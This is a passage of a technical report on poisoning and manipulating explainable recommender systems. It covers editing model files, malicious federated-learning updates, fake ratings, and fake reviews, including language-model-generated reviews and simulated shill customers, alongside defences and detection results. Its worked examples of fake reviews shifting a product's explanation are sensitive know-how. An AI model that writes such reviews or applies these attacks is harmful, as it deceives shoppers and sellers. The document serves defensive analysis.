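The word measure also ignores meaning. It gives "battery is good" and "battery is not good" a similarity of 0.87 because they share three words. Feature-level explanations avoid this problem because a program can check exactly which features appear.

### Measurements for a targeted test

A test of the phone maker's attack would start with target exposure, the share of shoppers whose top-K list contains the target item. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the usual goal of targeted attacks in these terms, as getting the target into as many users' lists as possible. Exposure alone says nothing about explanations, so the test also has to check whether the target appears with a feature that the shopper prefers. One score can combine the two:

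$$\text{Success} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbf{1}\bigl[T \in R_{u,K}\bigr]\;\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_u \in E_{u,T}\bigr]$$

$U$ is the set of shoppers the attacker wants to reach, $T$ is the target item, $f_u$ is the feature that shopper $u$ cares about most, and $E_{u,T}$ is the explanation shown with the target. The tester should take $f_u$ from the reviews, because an attack on the parameters could change the model's estimate of $f_u$.

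Dividing by all shoppers prevents a misleading result. Suppose that before the attack, 100 of 1,000 shoppers see the target phone, 50 of them with their preferred feature. After the attack, only 10 see it, 8 of them with that feature. The match rate among shoppers who see the phone rises from 50% to 80%, but the success rate among all shoppers falls from 5% to 0.8%.

A displayed feature can match the shopper's interests but be false of the item. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) scores these two properties separately. Its "fidelity", which differs from the fidelity discussed above, is whether the item has the feature, and its "attunement" is whether the user likes the feature. Showing "battery" for Phone T to a shopper who cares about batteries would be right on attunement but wrong on fidelity, which is the combination the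 phone maker wants. Of the paper's two ways to merge the scores, the permissive one would count this explanation as correct and the restrictive one would count it as a false alarm, so a test for manipulation should use the restrictive one or keep the scores separate.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that explanations can persuade users even when they are not factual. It therefore includes explanations that leave out the truth about the user's preferences and the recommender's method, and asks participants whether each explanation convinces them to watch the film. Fully testing the phone maker's attack would require asking shoppers a similar question.

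The effect on other items indicates how easily a shop might notice the manipulation. To measure this effect, the tester can calculate NDCG without the target item, the overlap between each shopper's old and new lists, and the overlap between the old and new explanations for items that stayed. When the target enters a five-item list, it displaces another item, so the overlap for that list is at most 4/5.

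Finally, the test needs a random-noise control, because some random perturbations will raise the target's exposure or display the right feature by luck. If a tester draws 99 random perturbations, the targeted one would have only a 1 in 100 chance of a higher success score than all of them if it were no better than random noise. The noise must have the same norm as the targeted perturbation over the same parameters, divided in the same way among embeddings and layers. Otherwise, the targeted perturbation might score higher only because it was concentrated on the phone's own embedding while the noise was spread across the whole catalogue.

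## How an attacker could reach the parameters, and what limits this

Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra had direct access to the trained EFM, A2CF and CountER models they perturbed. The researchers who ran the earlier stress tests on recommender embeddings had the same access to theirs. A phone maker would have to gain access to a model on someone else's servers or influence it remotely. There are four main ways to try.

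| Route | What the attacker must control | Control over the parameters | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the model file | The shop's storage, or its supplier's | Exact | Access control, signed files |
| Malicious updates in federated training | Some users' devices | Partial, renewed each round | Robust aggregation |
| Fake ratings or purchases | User accounts | Indirect, through retraining | Profile screening |
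| Fake reviews | Accounts that can post reviews | Not needed, because $Y$ changes | Review screening |

### Editing the model file

An employee or intruder who can overwrite the file that stores a trained model's parameters can set any of them to any value. The 2023 experiments assume this level of access. An FGSM perturbation also requires white-box knowledge and some data to compute the gradient, and promoting a phone through EFM's feature table requires knowing which row belongs to "battery".

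An attacker could also change the parameters before the file reaches the shop, for example at a contractor that trains the model. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found a significant risk to the whole model supply chain from Trojan attacks, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger.

Access control reduces the number of people who can overwrite the model file. A digital signature lets the server check, before it loads a model, that the file is exactly the one someone approved. The check takes little computing, and it catches a change of 0.001 to one weight as reliably as a completely different file. It doesn't help if the attacker can sign files or altered the model before anyone signed it. There appears to be no published measurement of how well these controls protect recommenders, so the argument for using them is based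 on how they work.

Retraining also limits the attack. If the shop trains each new model from random starting values, an edit lasts only until the next update. If training continues from the old parameters, part of the edit may remain.

### Malicious updates in federated training

In a federated recommender, each user's device stores that user's purchases and embedding, and helps train the parameters that all users share, such as the item embeddings. In each round, the server sends these parameters to a random selection of devices. Each device computes a gradient from its own data, and the server combines the gradients into one update. An attacker who controls some devices can make them send any numbers to the server.

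According to *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), such an attacker knows at least the learning rate, the model's structure and, whenever the server selects one of the attacker's devices, the current shared parameters. The attacker still cannot set the shared parameters at will, because honest devices also send gradients and the server may filter what it receives.

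For an obscure product, however, honest devices offer little resistance, because a device sends a gradient for an item only if that item is in its training data. If the attacker controls a share $m$ of the devices, and an honest device has the item with probability $p$, the expected malicious share of the gradients for that item is

$$\frac{m}{(1-m)\,p + m}$$

Suppose the server selects 1,000 devices, 50 of them malicious, and 1% of the honest ones have the target phone in their data. The phone's embedding then receives 50 malicious gradients and about 10 honest ones, so 84% of its gradients are malicious, although the attacker controls only 5% of the devices.

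The PIECK attack first finds popular items by watching which item embeddings change most between rounds. One version uses those embeddings in place of the private user embeddings, and trains the target item to score highly with them. On a million MovieLens film ratings, with 5% malicious users and matrix factorisation, the target reached the top ten recommendations of 98% of the honest users who had not already seen it, up from zero. The hit ratio, a measure of recommendation accuracy, fell only from 61.32% to 61.03%.

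Standard defences replace the server's simple sum with a rule that resists outliers. For example, median aggregation takes the median of each entry across the gradients, and Krum keeps the gradient most similar to the others. The table shows how several defences performed against this version of PIECK on a smaller MovieLens dataset. Exposure is the share of honest users whose top ten contained the target.

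| Defence | Exposure, matrix factorisation | Hit ratio, matrix factorisation | Exposure, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.39% | 57.69% | 100% |
| Limit on gradient size | 0.11% | 55.25% | 100% |
| Median | 0% | 54.93% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 48.52% | 55.89% | 100% |
| Krum | 0% | 51.33% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 79.04% | 55.25% | 100% |
| New defence | 0% | 55.89% | 0% |

The new defence adds two terms to the training loss on honest devices. One makes popular and unpopular items harder to tell apart, and the other keeps user embeddings unlike those of popular items. The defence added 0.47 seconds per training round for matrix factorisation and 1.13 seconds for the neural network. It targets the two techniques that PIECK uses, so an attacker with a different method might get around it.

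The median's success with matrix factorisation is surprising, because Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that it cannot protect rarely rated items. Their own formula suggests that the small number of films in this dataset may be the reason. Each honest device also trains on a random sample of items its user has not rated, and the dataset has only 1,682 films and about 106 ratings per user, so an unpopular film would be in roughly 7% of honest devices' data. That puts the malicious share at about 44%, just under half. A shop with tens of thousands of products would be closer to the 84% example, so the median would probably protect it less well. This doesn't explain why the median failed for the neural network on the same data.

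Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, used the same weakness for untargeted attacks. In data from the games platform Steam, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions, so an attacker with 5% of the devices, about 197, could outnumber the honest users of most items. With 3% malicious devices and no defence, their attacks lowered ranking scores by 47% to 98%. One of the most damaging attacks on Steam sent random noise. Random noise does far less harm in a one-off test with a fixed budget, but here the malicious devices all sent the same noise and could continue the attack over many rounds.

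An attacker can also choose which users see the target item. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of promoting health supplements to older people, whom an attacker might identify by their purchases of medicines or canes. On MovieLens, with 0.1% malicious users (about six accounts), the target items entered the top-five recommendations of every user in the chosen group who had not already interacted with them, but those of only 3.8% of other users. Overall accuracy did not fall. Median aggregation weakened the attack when the share of malicious users was very low, but it stopped working at about 1% and noticeably reduced recommendation quality. Bulyan aggregation sometimes made the attack stronger. A phone maker could use the same approach to reach shoppers who care about batteries.

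None of these three studies measured explanations. If A2CF were trained this way, its feature embeddings would be among the shared parameters, but the embedding for "battery" would be harder for an attacker to control than the embedding for one obscure phone. If 30% of honest devices sent gradients for the battery embedding, an attacker with 5% of all devices would supply only about 15% of the gradients for it.

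### Fake ratings and purchases

Most poisoning attacks need no access to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 of them, and only one requires the victim's parameters. The paper also reports that Amazon, Sony and eBay have suffered such attacks.

The usual obstacle is the number of accounts an attacker needs. According to Mao and colleagues, attackers have typically had to control more than 1% of users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. The IndirectAD attack works with 0.1% or 0.05%. The attacker trains a substitute model on public or partial data from the same platform, then uses it to find a "trigger item" that is easy to promote to the chosen users. Fake accounts interact with both the trigger and the target item, so the recommender learns to associate the two, and promoting the trigger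 also promotes the target.

The attack needs few accounts, but its effects on Amazon book data were modest. Ten fake users put the target item into the top 20 for 1.14% of the users the attacker chose, and five fake users did so for 0.38%. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts reached nobody. The published percentages are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests a group of roughly 1,050 users, so ten fake users may have reached about 12 people. When the attacker chose users at random instead of users with similar tastes, ten fake users reached 0.40%.

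Choosing some of the training data gives an attacker much less control over the parameters than editing the file, because training determines every parameter from all the data together. That control may be enough to raise an item's rank, but changing the stated reason for recommending it from "price" to "battery" would require the attacker to predict a much finer effect on a model they cannot see.

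Alohali's 2026 study appears to be the only one to examine explanations as well as rankings under this kind of poisoning. Alohali added 20 fake profiles to Amazon electronics data with 9,716 users. Each profile gave the target item five stars and 49 popular items one star. After retraining, a neural recommender showed the target to 17 of 1,000 users instead of 7. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs, also attributed an affected recommendation to different inputs than before. Alohali describes this shift in two ways, once as an internal item factor becoming dominant and once as brand and design gaining influence while price lost it. The result suggests that poisoning can disturb explanations, but it is not evidence that an attacker can choose the new explanation.

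### Fake reviews

A phone maker who wants a better battery score could more simply post fake reviews, because the score in $Y$ comes from reviews. Suppose reviewers have praised Phone T's battery three times and criticised it four times. The difference is −1, which gives a score of 2.08. Three fake reviews praising the battery would change the difference to +2 and raise the score to 4.52. For the shopper in the earlier examples, Phone T's total would then be about 46 points, ahead of Phone A's 42, and the matching rule would give "battery" as the reason.

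Three fake complaints would also lower a rival's battery score from 4.52 to 2.08. The number of fake reviews needed depends on the difference between the number of compliments and complaints, so a phone with 40 more complaints than compliments would need 42 fake reviews praising its battery to reach 4.52.

These changes affect CountER as soon as the shop recomputes $Y$, without retraining. A2CF also keeps scores from reviews, but the shop would first have to update its completed tables. EFM displays its own predicted scores, so the fake reviews would take effect after its next training run. Vijayaraghavan and Mohapatra's adversarial training would offer little protection against such a large jump in one score.

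Software can already write such reviews on request. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes R-Trojan, which prompts a language model with a topic and a sentiment. An attacker could enter "battery" and "positive", the same information the extraction software looks for. Yang and colleagues found the resulting reviews incoherent and sometimes factually wrong, and their own system uses newer models to write more convincing ones.

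*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by simulating whole customers, with ages, jobs and interests that would make them likely to want the target. The attacker needs little more than the item's title and category. The simulated customers also mention the target's features in reviews of unrelated products. This might help the attacker against recommenders that use review text directly, but it could backfire with $Y$, because praising the battery in a review of a rival phone would raise the rival's battery score.

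These three attacks are meant to change ratings or rankings. Their effect on feature-level explanations follows from the formula for $Y$, but apparently no experiment has tested it on a working recommender.

### When explanations help the attacker

*The Dark Side of Explanations* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2023) presents H-CARS, an attack that uses explanations to learn how a hidden recommender works. It does not try to alter the explanations.

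The attacker requests counterfactual explanations through the recommender's public interface. Each explanation is the smallest set of a user's past items whose removal would drop a recommendation from the list. For example, a film might appear only because the user had watched two particular thrillers. The attacker uses these explanations and part of the interaction data to train a substitute model, then finds an embedding that would make the target item rank well and designs fake users whose activity should move the real embedding in that direction.

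With 5% fake users on MovieLens, H-CARS put a target item in the top ten of 0.91% of users, compared with 0.86% for the best rival attack. When the attacker had less training data, the figures were 0.35% and 0.29%. The advantage is small, and the explanations it uses consist of past items, not product features. CountER's explanations might leak similar information, because they also show which changes would remove an item from the list. A shop could limit how many explanations each account can request, though this would also inconvenience researchers and some customers.

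### Screening accounts and reviews

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* describes filtering out fake users and misleading items as one main type of defence. The evidence from IndirectAD is mixed. Mao and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An existing detector scored at most 0.22, so it fails as it stands. But because it consistently rated fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones, reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78.

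A simple detection test based on which items appear together had an AUC of 0.72 when all ten fake accounts contained both the trigger and the target. When only 30% did, the attack was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.61, but its reach fell from 0.74% to 0.40% of users. Mao and colleagues did not test the attack against the bot detection, registration limits and fraud checks of a real platform.

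Monitoring overall accuracy is not enough to detect an attack. In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) added fake accounts to recommenders that use graph contrastive learning, a training method intended to make them more robust. Overall accuracy remained steady, but the target items gained more exposure than in a simpler model. The method spreads embeddings more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to many users. Niche products normally benefit from this, and so does an attacker promoting one.

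### Comparing explanations before and after an update

A shop can run the old and new models on the same user–item pairs and measure how much the displayed features overlap. Alohali recommends a similar check each time developers test or release a model, with a sudden drop in overlap treated as a warning. The study does not test how often such a check would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

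False alarms could be a serious problem. In Alohali's test of a text-based recommender, the average overlap between the old and new explanations was 0.24 when deliberate word changes altered a recommendation and 0.28 when random synonyms did. The overlap score therefore barely distinguished an attack from harmless rewording.

Ordinary retraining also changes many explanations, and an attack on a single phone hardly affects an average over thousands of products. Looking for changes that favour one seller would therefore be more informative than the average change. Comparing the old and new $Y$ would also help, because a jump in one phone's battery score can be traced directly to the reviews that caused it.

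### What a small ε leaves out

The budget ε measures how far the parameters move, not how hard they are to reach or how easily the shop would notice the change. Changing one weight in a model file requires the same write access as replacing all of them.

Limiting the size of each gradient does not always limit an attack's effect. In the PIECK test, the target's exposure in the neural recommender stayed at 100% under such a limit. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another attack, PipAttack, that keeps its malicious gradients close to the originals to avoid detection.

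An attacker who creates fake accounts chooses the number of profiles but cannot set ε. Fake reviews can change CountER's explanation without changing any parameter, in which case ε is zero.
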